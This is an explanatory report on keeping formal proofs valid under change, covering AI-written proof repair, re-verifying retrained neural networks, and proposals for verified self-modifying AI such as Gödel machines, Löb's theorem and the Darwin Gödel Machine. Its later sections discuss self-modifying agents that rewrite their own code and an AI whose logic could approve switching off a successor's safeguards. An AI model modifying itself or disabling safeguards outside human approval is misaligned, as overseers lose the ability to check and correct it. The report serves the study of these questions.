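This is less than `R` whenever `r` is less than `s × R`. If an attempt costs 5% as much as a new proof, it is worth making if it succeeds more than 5% of the time. Repairs for simple changes succeed far more often than that. In the RefactorProof experiment, changing one name repaired nearly all the eligible reference proofs.

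A team can mix the two by keeping the lemma statements and regenerating only the proofs that fail, which preserves most of the old work. The CertiGC repair roughly followed this pattern, with the lower-level proofs staying in place while Codex worked on the parts above them. Regenerating everything looks most attractive when a proof has become slow or so tangled that each repair causes further failures.

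Neither method helps if the property has become false, so a team that regenerates proofs automatically needs a way to stop and look for a counterexample. The bugs Claude found suggest that current models can do this, at least for crashes, where a single bad input proves the property false.

### Time to check the proofs

Cheap writing doesn't make checking free. Project Everest's build gets through about 1.3 million lines in two hours. At that rate, the newer proofs would take this long on a similar server:

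| Proof | Lines | Estimated checking time |
|---|---|---|
| One average entry point in the Anthropic project | 750,000 | 1.2 hours |
| AlphaProof Code's proof about Signal | 6.5 million | 10 hours |
| All 239 entry points | 180 million | 11.5 days |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because F\*, Lean and Rocq do different amounts of work per line. They suggest that one final check after an update is practical, especially because a change to one library doesn't affect the other 122.

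But a prover runs the checker many times while it searches for a proof. Each failed attempt takes computing time, and a slow check delays the agent. Codex recompiled single files during most of its work on CertiGC and ran full builds only when the parts had to fit together. Tools like iCoq, which rerun only the affected proofs, should be even more useful when an agent makes the edits than when a person does.

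Checking long proofs could come to cost more than writing them. A team pays to write a proof once per change, but it may check that proof on every proposed edit and again whenever it upgrades the proof assistant. A prover that produced 100,000 lines instead of 750,000 would save money on every check. A simple pass-or-fail reward doesn't favor shorter proofs, though a developer could add a penalty for length or checking time.

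### Proofs that nobody has read

People will never read most of these proofs, because reading 180 million lines at one line per second, day and night, would take almost six years.

One objection to formal verification in the 1970s was that mathematicians trust a proof because other people read it, discuss it and reuse its ideas, and nobody would do that for a long, dull proof about a program. Gavran (2026) revisits this argument in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, now that AI has made verification popular. Gavran observes that people already don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, which makes some other assurance of correctness more valuable.

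The usual reply is that a small proof checker has verified every line, much more thoroughly than a person would. This is a good answer to the worry that a generated proof contains a mistake.

This argument is less convincing for maintenance. When a proof breaks, somebody has to work out whether the script or the program is at fault, and if nobody has read the proof, they have no explanation to start from. An agent can read it instead, as Codex did with CertiGC, but the team then relies on agents to understand the proof as well as to write it.

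An AI prover that generates millions of strange proofs and keeps whatever passes is also more likely than a person to run into a soundness bug in the checker, like those the Everest team found in F\*. The risk is lower in Lean and Rocq, which check proofs with a much smaller trusted program than F\* does. Running a second, independent checker would reduce it further.

### Relying on one model

Once a checker has accepted a proof, the proof's validity doesn't depend on which model wrote it or whether the company behind that model stays open. But a team that has always relied on one model may struggle with the next repair if the company withdraws the model, raises its price or blocks a certain kind of security work.

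The choice of model affects proof maintenance. In the RefactorProof experiment, one model's proofs remained valid after structural rewrites about twice as often as another's. A team that switches models may also have to redo its prompts and tools.

Still, this looks manageable. Sun and colleagues have published the weights of their 32-billion-parameter model, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep running it. When they gave TopoVerus's counterexamples to other models, those models repaired up to 64.3% more proofs than they did with their own step-by-step diagnoses. This suggests useful information about a failed proof can pass from one model to another. Teams could help by keeping lemma statements readable and noting why each invariant is there, as they would for a new human colleague.

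A team that depends on a single human proof expert has a similar problem, and in some respects a worse one, because it can't copy the expert or keep an old version available.

### Specifications still need a reader

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model of the program become the bottleneck. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in specification and modeling requiring experts. However, the studies they cite are by other people and support the argument fairly well.

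A language model may describe a different program from the real one. The SysMoBench benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

In another case, a formal model of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, stored the votes it received in a set. The real program replaces a server's old vote with its new one, so if a server votes for A and then for B, the program keeps only B, while the formal model keeps both. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

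A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions can never hold. Cornish and colleagues gave a model a deliberately wrong step to formalize, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45. The model wrote the step as a theorem about natural numbers. No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. A proof checker would accept this.

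Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. For Verus, models wrote specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so a team can't safely leave the whole review to them.

All this concerns new specifications. In maintenance, the human work depends on how often the specification changes. Upgrading the prover or speeding up a midpoint calculation leaves it unchanged. For such changes, a strong AI prover could bring the human work close to zero, because people have already reviewed the theorem and the new proof only has to prove the same theorem. In the old record, the renamed lemmas in Isabelle and the small speed-ups in seL4 are changes of this kind.

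New features are harder. If work on seL4's mixed-criticality support started today, AI might save much of the work of proving its invariants for roughly 500 C functions, but somebody would still have to decide what it means for the kernel to share processor time correctly. For AlphaProof Code, people have to trust about 26,000 lines. A careful reader would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to review them the first time, assuming 100 lines per hour. A later change might touch only a few hundred of those lines, and people can reuse the processor definitions for other programs.

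The no-crash proofs avoid most of this burden, since "doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every library. But they can become outdated without failing. If a new release adds a function that no fuzz test calls, the prover can restore every old theorem and still leave the new function uncovered. Someone has to notice that the list needs another entry point.

A team can catch some bad specifications with little effort. For the theorem about 3ˣ = 5, it could use the prover to search for a value of `x` that satisfies the assumption, and the search would find none. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They also prefer an automatic translator to a language model for turning code into a formal model, because fixing one bad translation rule fixes every place that uses it.

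AI can also help with the review. The audit that found the outdated invariant in CertiGC's specifications was part of the work with Codex.

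## What has to be proved again when a neural network is retrained?

Retraining a neural network changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The network then usually has to be verified again, because the proof covers one exact set of weights. Researchers can reuse some of the old work after a small change, and a few kinds of proof hold for a range of weights. But they have tested these methods mostly on networks that are tiny compared with today's language models.

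### Weights instead of code

Retraining a neural network changes its weights but not the code that runs it, so a proof about that code can stay valid. A theorem about the network's behaviour, however, includes the weights in its statement. A typical theorem is that the network with these particular weights gives the right answer for every input in some region. If any weight changes, the old theorem doesn't cover the new network.

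*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a typical change to a program affects a small part of it, while most updates to a network change weights across one or many layers. When seL4's developers added reply capabilities, the engineers could at least list the places where the kernel now created a capability. After retraining, every part of the network may have changed.

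A network also has few parts with a stable meaning. Engineers can keep using a lemma about a kernel function as long as the function still meets its specification. An individual neuron has no specification, because nobody decided what it should do, and retraining may change what it does.

Networks are easier than kernels in one respect. A tool called a verifier searches for the proof automatically, so nobody writes a proof script. Proving a retrained network again therefore takes mostly computing time, and the specification often stays the same when the weights change.

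### Bounds and branches

Most leading verifiers combine two techniques, which a very small network is enough to show:

```
p = ReLU(x)
q = ReLU(-x)
y = 1.5 - p - q
```

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose `x` lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires `y` to be positive.

*Bound propagation* works out a range for each value from the ranges before it. Here `p` and `q` each lie between 0 and 1, so `y` is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is inconclusive. The true minimum is 0.5, because `p` and `q` can't both be 1, but the ranges don't record that connection. The best tools keep linear formulas instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of these connections but not all.

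*Branching* splits the problem into cases. If `x` is at least 0, then `q` is 0 and `y` is at least 0.5. If `x` is negative, then `p` is 0 and `y` is again at least 0.5. Both cases satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete. When the verifier can't settle a case, it splits that case again. If it finds an input that violates the specification, it stops and reports that input.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. In practice, many neurons are always on or always off for the inputs in question, and the verifier doesn't need to split them into separate cases.

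### What current verifiers can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation and branching on graphics processors.

Many of the tasks concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an image can't change how the network classifies it. Others concern a controller's stability, limits on power flow in an electricity grid, or the advice a network gives to aircraft on a collision course. These are some of the winner's results:

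| Benchmark | Networks | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 aircraft advisory networks, 300 neurons each | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Two sentence classifiers, 128 hidden neurons each | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | One image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | One image classifier with 19 main layers | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Two image classifiers with 19 and 21 main layers | 200 | 80% |
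| Certified training | Six image classifiers trained to be robust | 60 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | Two image classifiers with two and three layers | 200 | 61.5% |

A task counts as "solved" if a tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. The designers removed the easiest tasks from several of the image benchmarks, so the lower percentages understate how often the tools succeed on ordinary inputs.

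VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks are easier than that size suggests because they allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possible images to check than if the whole image could vary. The vision transformers use the same basic architecture as language models, but their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verification might be feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even for these small networks, the specification allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

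One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks. I'd treat this cautiously because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. This benchmark can't reliably expose false reports of success, since its designers had filtered out nearly all the tasks with known counterexamples.

The safeNLP benchmark is the closest of these to language models, but the verifier checks only a small classifier. The classifier's input is a list of numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. The specification covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. If the numbers for a new rewording fall outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it.

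Verification can also be slow, even for networks of this size. For the certified training benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, and 2,994 of them timed out. One network accounted for 1,433 of the timeouts. Run one at a time, those 1,433 checks would take nearly 400 hours without producing an answer, and a team would have to spend that time again after every retraining.

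*Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification* (Singh, 2022) puts the number of specifications for a safety-critical network at roughly 10,000 to 100,000. At ten seconds each, 100,000 checks take 11.6 days on one machine. If some fail, the developers repair or retrain the network and then need to run the checks again.

Harmless rewrites can also cause problems for neural network verification, as they did for Lean proofs and SMT solvers. The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks that each compute the same function as an older network but are harder to verify, because more of their neurons switch between on and off. The two best tools solved all 120 tasks, while the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 78%.

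### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program that has not itself been proved correct. The competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They recorded one for α,β-CROWN, in a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verified checker for Marabou, a verifier that can output its proofs. The checker's own correctness proof doesn't depend on any particular network, so it stays valid when somebody retrains one. The competition's organisers would eventually like to require every tool to output proofs, but they don't yet.

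Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one people run. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round each result. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can therefore appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. The midpoint example had the same sort of gap, between unlimited integers and 32-bit integers.

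### How much change a margin can absorb

Sometimes a simple calculation shows that the old proof still covers the new weights. Consider a network with just one output and no ReLUs:

`f = 2a − b + 1.5`

The inputs `a` and `b` lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires `f` to be positive. The minimum of `f` is 0.5, at `a = 0` and `b = 1`, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Suppose retraining changes the two weights by −0.1 and −0.2. For any allowed input, the output changes by `−0.1a − 0.2b`, so it falls by at most 0.3. The new minimum is therefore at least 0.2, and `f` stays positive without a new proof.

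Suppose the weights change by −0.3 and −0.4 instead. The output can fall by up to 0.7, so the test guarantees only that the output is at least 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The new function is `1.7a − 1.4b + 1.5`, and its true minimum is 0.1. The property still holds, but the test can't show it, so somebody has to redo the proof.

The test is too pessimistic because it combines two worst cases that never happen together. The original function is lowest when `a` is 0, but the drop of 0.7 occurs only when `a` is 1. Redoing the proof is trivial here, but for a large network it could take hours, and the new run might time out.

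Ugare and colleagues prove a general version of this test for changes to a network's last layer. The old division into cases still works if:

`size of the weight change ≤ margin / (size of the output condition × largest input to the last layer)`

Each size is a Euclidean length, the square root of a sum of squares. In the example, the margin is 0.5, the output condition has size 1, and the largest input, (1, 1), has size 1.41. The limit is therefore about 0.35. The first change has size 0.22 and passes, while the second has size 0.5 and fails.

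This theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers. A small change there alters the inputs to every later layer, and those layers can amplify the change. The theorem may also allow only small changes to the weights, because the specification with the smallest margin sets the limit. If 99,999 specifications hold comfortably and one barely holds, almost any update requires at least one new proof.

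### Reusing the old search

If the margin is too small, the old proof can still show the verifier where to look. In the ReLU example, the verifier first tried all inputs together, failed, and then split on the sign of `x`. Suppose retraining changes the network to this:

`y = 1.5 − ReLU(1.2x) − ReLU(−0.9x)`

A fresh run would again fail on the undivided problem, with a bound of −0.6. A verifier that reuses the old split can skip that attempt and start with the two cases, where the bounds are 0.3 and 0.6.

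Ugare and colleagues built this idea into a tool called IVAN. It keeps the tree of splits from the old proof, removes splits that helped little, and favours those that helped a lot. In their small example, a fresh proof takes nine bound computations, reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the trimmed tree takes three. IVAN computes new bounds for the new weights in every remaining case, so a badly chosen tree can slow the proof but can't make a false property pass.

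The researchers tested IVAN mainly on quantised networks, whose weights have been rounded to take up less memory. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh run for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. In the best case it was 43 times as fast, cutting the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Coarser rounding reduced the gain on all five image classifiers. For the deepest one, the speedup fell from 3.2 times with 16-bit weights to 1.25 times with 8-bit weights.

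They also changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage:

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 1.65× | 1.57× | 0.87× |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.97× | 0.57× | 0.57× |
| Convolutional, small photos | 1.29× | 1.09× | 0.69× |
| Wider convolutional, small photos | 1.42× | 1.08× | 0.96× |
| Deeper convolutional, small photos | 1.32× | 1.06× | 1.05× |

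A figure below 1 means reuse was slower than starting again. At 10%, this happened on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test is harsher than most practical updates, since methods like fine-tuning often concentrate on certain layers. That seems reasonable for light fine-tuning. But if a team trains a network from a new random start, its weights may have little in common with the old ones, and I expect the old tree to be useless.

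The speedups are also modest compared with the size of the job. If 100,000 checks take 11.6 days, a 2.4-fold speedup still leaves almost five days. The networks in these tests had fewer than 10,000 neurons, and nobody knows whether the gains would be similar for much larger ones.

An earlier tool, FANC, reuses a different part of the proof. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) tested it on quantised networks and on pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. FANC uses *templates*, which are regions of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has shown that the rest of the network gives the right answer. If the values for a new set of inputs fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

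FANC adapts templates from the original network to the changed one. This made verifying robustness up to 4.1 times as fast for attacks such as rotating an image, brightening it, or covering part of it with a patch. Unlike IVAN, FANC is limited to certain properties and builds on verifiers that sometimes fail to prove a true property.

Templates don't always save time, even when the weights stay the same. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that reusing an existing policy for placing templates can make verification slower. Their tool, FastCert, chooses where to put templates and leaves them out if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.3 times as fast as the existing method. In one test with 750,000 queries about ten images of digits, FastCert was 1.41 times as fast as verification without templates, compared with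 1.28 times for the existing method.

Some conclusions from an old proof are false for new weights. Elsaleh and colleagues' verifier records *conflicts*, combinations of neuron states that can't occur together, and reuses them in later queries. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but the reuse is sound only when the network is unchanged and the new query is a stricter version of the old one. In the ReLU example, `p` and `q` can't both be positive. If retraining changes `q` to `ReLU(0.2 − x)`, both are 0.1 when `x` is 0.1. A verifier that still relied on the old conflict could skip a case that contains a real violation.

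### Proving a property for many weights at once

Another approach is to prove the property for a whole region of weights before anyone retrains the network. Any update that stays inside the region then needs no new proof. In the example with two inputs, write the function as:

`f = v·a + w·b + 1.5`

One short proof shows that the output is never below 0.1 when `v` is between 0 and 4 and `w` is between −1.4 and 1. The update to `v` = 1.7 and `w` = −1.4 is within these ranges, so it needs no new proof, even though it failed the earlier test.

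*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for such regions automatically and tries to make them as large as possible. If an update would leave the region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside. For example, if training produces weights of 1.8 and −1.7, which would let `f` fall to −0.2, the method uses 1.8 and −1.4 instead. This works regardless of which data or training algorithm produced the update.

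The researchers tested this method on small image tasks, hate speech classification, and adapting a model to several languages. The method matched or beat existing ways to keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks, and those existing ways give no guarantee.

However, they guarantee only average performance, such as accuracy on an earlier task. A network can keep 95% accuracy overall while starting to fail on a particular kind of input. They also estimate the average from a finite sample, so the result holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

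The region also limits what the network can learn. A region that contains only the original weights is safe but allows no updates. When a network learns several tasks in turn, each update has to stay inside the regions for all the previous tasks, and the overlap between those regions can shrink but not grow as tasks are added. If useful weights lie outside the overlap, the developers have to find and prove a new region or accept worse performance on the new task.

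### Following a training run

Related work calculates a range that contains every set of weights a training run could produce. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses this range to limit the damage an attacker can cause by tampering with the training data. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses the same kind of range for privacy. It proves that if a prediction stays within a limit for every set of weights in the range, it does so for every model the run could produce.

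*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) builds the range one training step at a time:

1. Start from fixed weights.
2. For each training example, bound the gradient, which determines how the example would adjust the weights, for any weights in the current range.
3. Allow for up to `k` examples that someone might add or remove.
4. Apply the lowest and highest possible updates to get the next range.

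For example, suppose a weight starts at 1, each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, and the first gradient lies between −0.2 and 0.3. After one step, the weight is between 0.97 and 1.02. The next gradient depends on this uncertain weight, so it might lie in a wider range, between −0.25 and 0.35. After two steps, the weight is between 0.935 and 1.045, a range more than twice as wide as after one step.

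Training runs can have many thousands of steps. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) explains that these errors accumulate and can make the ranges grow extremely large, even when the real training run would converge. Its method avoids this by calculating the possible updates exactly, which gives much tighter ranges but requires more computation.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also found that the bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and tighter when training limits the size of each gradient. Its experiments include language models with roughly one to two billion parameters, but the training run it bounds adjusts only a small classifier that takes its inputs from the language model.

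These methods cover variations on a known training run. They would apply if someone retrained the network after deleting ten users' data, as long as `k` was at least ten, but not if someone retrained it on next month's data, which could differ from the old data in every example.

### Fine-tuning language models

Guarantees for language models are much weaker so far. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tries to predict whether a model will forget a given fact during fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It uses short test runs at the start to bound the forgetting of each fact. The formal guarantee applies only to a simplified linear model of the training process, but in experiments the bounds mostly held for the real model too.

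The alternative is to fine-tune the model repeatedly and check whether it retains the fact each time. If it does in all of 59 runs, you can be 95% confident that the chance of forgetting the fact is below 5%. The test runs for the bound took about as much compute as 38 such runs when fine-tuning lasted 40 steps, and 68 when it lasted 80, so for the longer runs the bound took more compute than repeating the fine-tuning 59 times. Both lengths are very short, and the experiments covered only 64 facts at a time.

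*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) instead proves that an update followed agreed rules, without revealing the weights. The rules can require the update to be small, to affect few weights, or to have a simple mathematical structure. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the proof was 1.7 MB and took about 10 milliseconds to check.

This proof covers how the weights changed, but not how the model behaves. A small update can still do harm, as the example with two inputs shows. But if someone had already proved a region of weights safe, a proof like this could show outsiders that an update stayed inside it. So far, nobody has found a useful region like that for a whole language model.

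### Properties that hold for any weights

Some network designs guarantee a property whatever weights training chooses, so that property doesn't have to be proved again after retraining. For example, the output of `f = u²·a + 1` never falls when `a` rises, whatever the weight `u` is, because a square can't be negative.

*Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a result of this sort for a type of layer used to model RNA interference, which cells use to switch genes off. The layer responds in a consistent direction for every allowed setting of its weights, so the result holds whatever optimiser, dataset or number of training steps is used.

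This approach works when the design alone guarantees the property. A design can guarantee, for example, that the output rises with a particular input. No known design guarantees that a model gives truthful answers, because that depends on what the model has learned.

### Compact proofs of what a model has learned

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the named parts that networks lack. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights carry out a task. People who can explain the method a network has learned can use that explanation to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input.

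The researchers trained small one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They found that the models do this in two stages:

- One part of the model pays more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by one increases its share of attention relative to the others by a factor of about 3.4.
- Another part copies whatever the model is paying attention to.

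The position of each number hardly matters, which makes a shorter proof possible. The model treats the last number specially, so for the input 5, 20, 60, 40, the proof keeps 40 in last place and 60 as the largest number. The proof then uses simpler inputs in which the other numbers are all the same, such as 5, 5, 60, 40 and 20, 20, 60, 40. The researchers proved that if the model gets every simpler version right, it also gets the original right. The proof therefore has to check far fewer than the 16.8 million possible inputs.

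They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which make different trade-offs between length and strength. Here are four of them, with averages over 151 models:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate several parts more crudely | 2 million | 28.3% |

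The models' true accuracy was about 99.9%, so the shorter proofs guarantee much less accuracy than the models achieve. The second proof still seems a good tradeoff, since it takes about four million times less computation than the first and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

Each proof combines a general theorem with the result of a calculation on one model's weights. The theorem is that this calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. After retraining, the theorem is still true, so only the calculation has to run again. For the second proof in the table, that takes 34 million operations, or a fraction of a second on a modern computer.

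In that sense the proof survives retraining very well. The 151 models were trained from separate random starts, which is a bigger change than fine-tuning, yet the second proof's guarantee varied between them with a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. The researchers also checked the approach on another 604 models, which read lists of numbers that differed in length.

But the guarantee is only useful if the new model uses roughly the method that the proof is based on. All 151 models had learned the same method. If retraining led to a different method, the calculation would still give a valid lower bound, but the bound might be close to zero even if the model was accurate. This would be the network equivalent of a false invariant. Someone would have to work out the new method and prove a new theorem, which takes human or AI effort as well as computing time.

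Gross and colleagues found that unexplained parts of the model are the main obstacle to short proofs. Their explanation left small errors in several of the model's matrices. These errors mostly cancelled out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination. For example, ten errors of up to 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3 or less, while the worst case is 1. The gap gets much bigger when the errors pass through several matrices. In one case the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

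This happened in a single-layer model, and the researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest, as one option, giving up worst-case proofs and arguing about typical errors instead. That might work for larger models, but it would provide a weaker kind of assurance than the proofs for seL4 or CompCert.

Later work has used the method mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-ups by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It describes compact proofs as a test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple, since a better explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. The same test could be useful after retraining. If the guarantee drops for a new version while its measured accuracy stays the same, the model has probably changed how it does the task, and people should examine it before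 relying on the old explanation.

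## Which proposals for verified AI can cope with frequent change?

A proposal for verified AI copes best with frequent change if its theorems don't depend on the part that changes. A proof about a small checker stays valid however often the model is retrained, whereas a proof about the model's weights holds only until the next training run. But theorems that don't depend on the weights guarantee much less about what the model does.

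| Proposal | What stays fixed | What needs a new proof | What nobody has proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove each self-modification first | The starting axioms and the goal | Every modification | That the axioms describe the real world |
| Prove properties of the model | The specification, and sometimes a general theorem | Every new set of weights outside a region already proved safe | Anything people can't express as a condition on the network's numbers |
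| Check each action | The checker, its rules and its model of the world | The checker, when its rules or world model change | That the world model is accurate, or that the AI gets anything useful done |
| Verify the surrounding software | The software's specification | Any part of the software that changes | Whether the model's answers are true or safe |

### Proving each self-modification first

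The most demanding proposal is for an AI to prove that a change to itself is beneficial before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked this out as a full design. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The search produces proposed rewrites, each with a candidate proof, and the machine carries out a rewrite only if it has proved this:

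`expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the program as it is`

Utility is a formal measure of success, such as total future reward, that accounts for the computing resources used. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns one point every 100 steps. A proposed rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install and doubles the rate. Rewriting now earns 999,000 / 50 = 19,980 points, while never rewriting earns 10,000. The machine must also compare rewriting now with waiting, because the unchanged program would keep searching and might find something better. This comparison lets Schmidhuber prove that the machine never accepts a rewrite when waiting for another would be better, as long as its axioms are consistent.

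Those axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment, the laws of probability and the machine's initial program. The machine can also record contents of its memory, including new inputs, as theorems, so it doesn't need a new axiom for each ordinary fact it learns. It can replace its axioms or utility function, but only after using the old ones to prove that the change is an improvement.

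This design reuses very little after a change, because every rewrite needs its own proof. If engineers move the machine to a processor that behaves differently, the hardware axioms become false and any proof that used them no longer applies. A false axiom about the environment is worse because no proof fails, so the machine could keep making harmful rewrites that are provably good according to its axioms.

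The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove than total ones. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth a negligible installation time, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or not making it. In seL4, too, small speed-ups with no visible effect on behaviour took the least work to re-prove.

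The main argument for going to this trouble concerns risk that accumulates. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which then do the same. Yudkowsky's introduction to it argues that self-modifications shouldn't each carry a significant independent chance of catastrophe. If each one has a 0.1% chance, the total after 1,000 modifications is:

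`1 - 0.999^1000 = 63%`

Proofs avoid this accumulation if the axioms are true, since a correct proof from true axioms can't have a false conclusion. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, that risk doesn't grow with each modification, but every proof shares it, so a single false axiom could undermine them all at once.

### Löb's theorem

An AI that reasons by proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

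Let T be the axioms and rules that the AI uses. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict every action the successor will take, so it needs a general reason to trust the successor's proofs. For each possible action, T would have to prove:

`if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe`

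By Löb's theorem, T can prove the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that the action is safe. So if T could prove that statement for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including switching off all the successor's safeguards, and would be useless for choosing actions.

Here is the argument. Let P stand for "the action is safe", and assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Using a method of Gödel's, we can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". T can then reason as follows:

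1. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S.
2. T can check its own proof of S, so it proves "T proves S". Putting these together, T proves P.
3. By the assumption, P is then true. So if T proves S, then P.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
5. Since T proves S, step 3 gives P.

One proposal is to give each successor a slightly weaker formal system. T can include an axiom that a weaker system is trustworthy, and that system can include a similar axiom about a still weaker one. But an AI that starts with 100 levels can approve only 100 generations. If the AI were replaced every week, the levels would run out in less than two years.

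Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but describe these as only a partial answer. Their formalism uses ordinary logic, where learning a new fact never invalidates an old conclusion. In probabilistic reasoning it can, and they leave open how a self-modifying agent that reasons this way should make decisions.

Some self-modifications avoid the obstacle. If the new version takes exactly the same actions and only uses less memory, the AI can prove that the two versions are equivalent. It doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy, because the new version's actions are no riskier than the old one's. The obstacle also doesn't arise when people maintain a proof in Rocq, since their reasons for trusting Rocq don't have to be theorems of Rocq. Nor does it arise when a company replaces one model with the next, as long as people or a fixed external checker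 approve the replacement.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's introduction, one critic argued that a self-improving AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one design is unlikely to matter. One of the critic's examples was a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules based on which ones win. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful because people can then state exactly what the model can't do. That is a fair reply, but the self-modifying systems researchers have since built look more like the chess program.

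### Replacing the proof with a test

The best-known of these systems dropped the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that such a proof is impossible in practice for most self-modifications. For example, giving a coding agent another tool may seem helpful, but whether it helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and what the agent is working on, and no realistic set of axioms describes either well enough to prove it.

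Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an earlier agent, which reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten coding tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to 200 in total.

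After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on another benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so the tests had selected for more than skill at one benchmark. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, but the speed of change is still relevant. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new version roughly every four hours.

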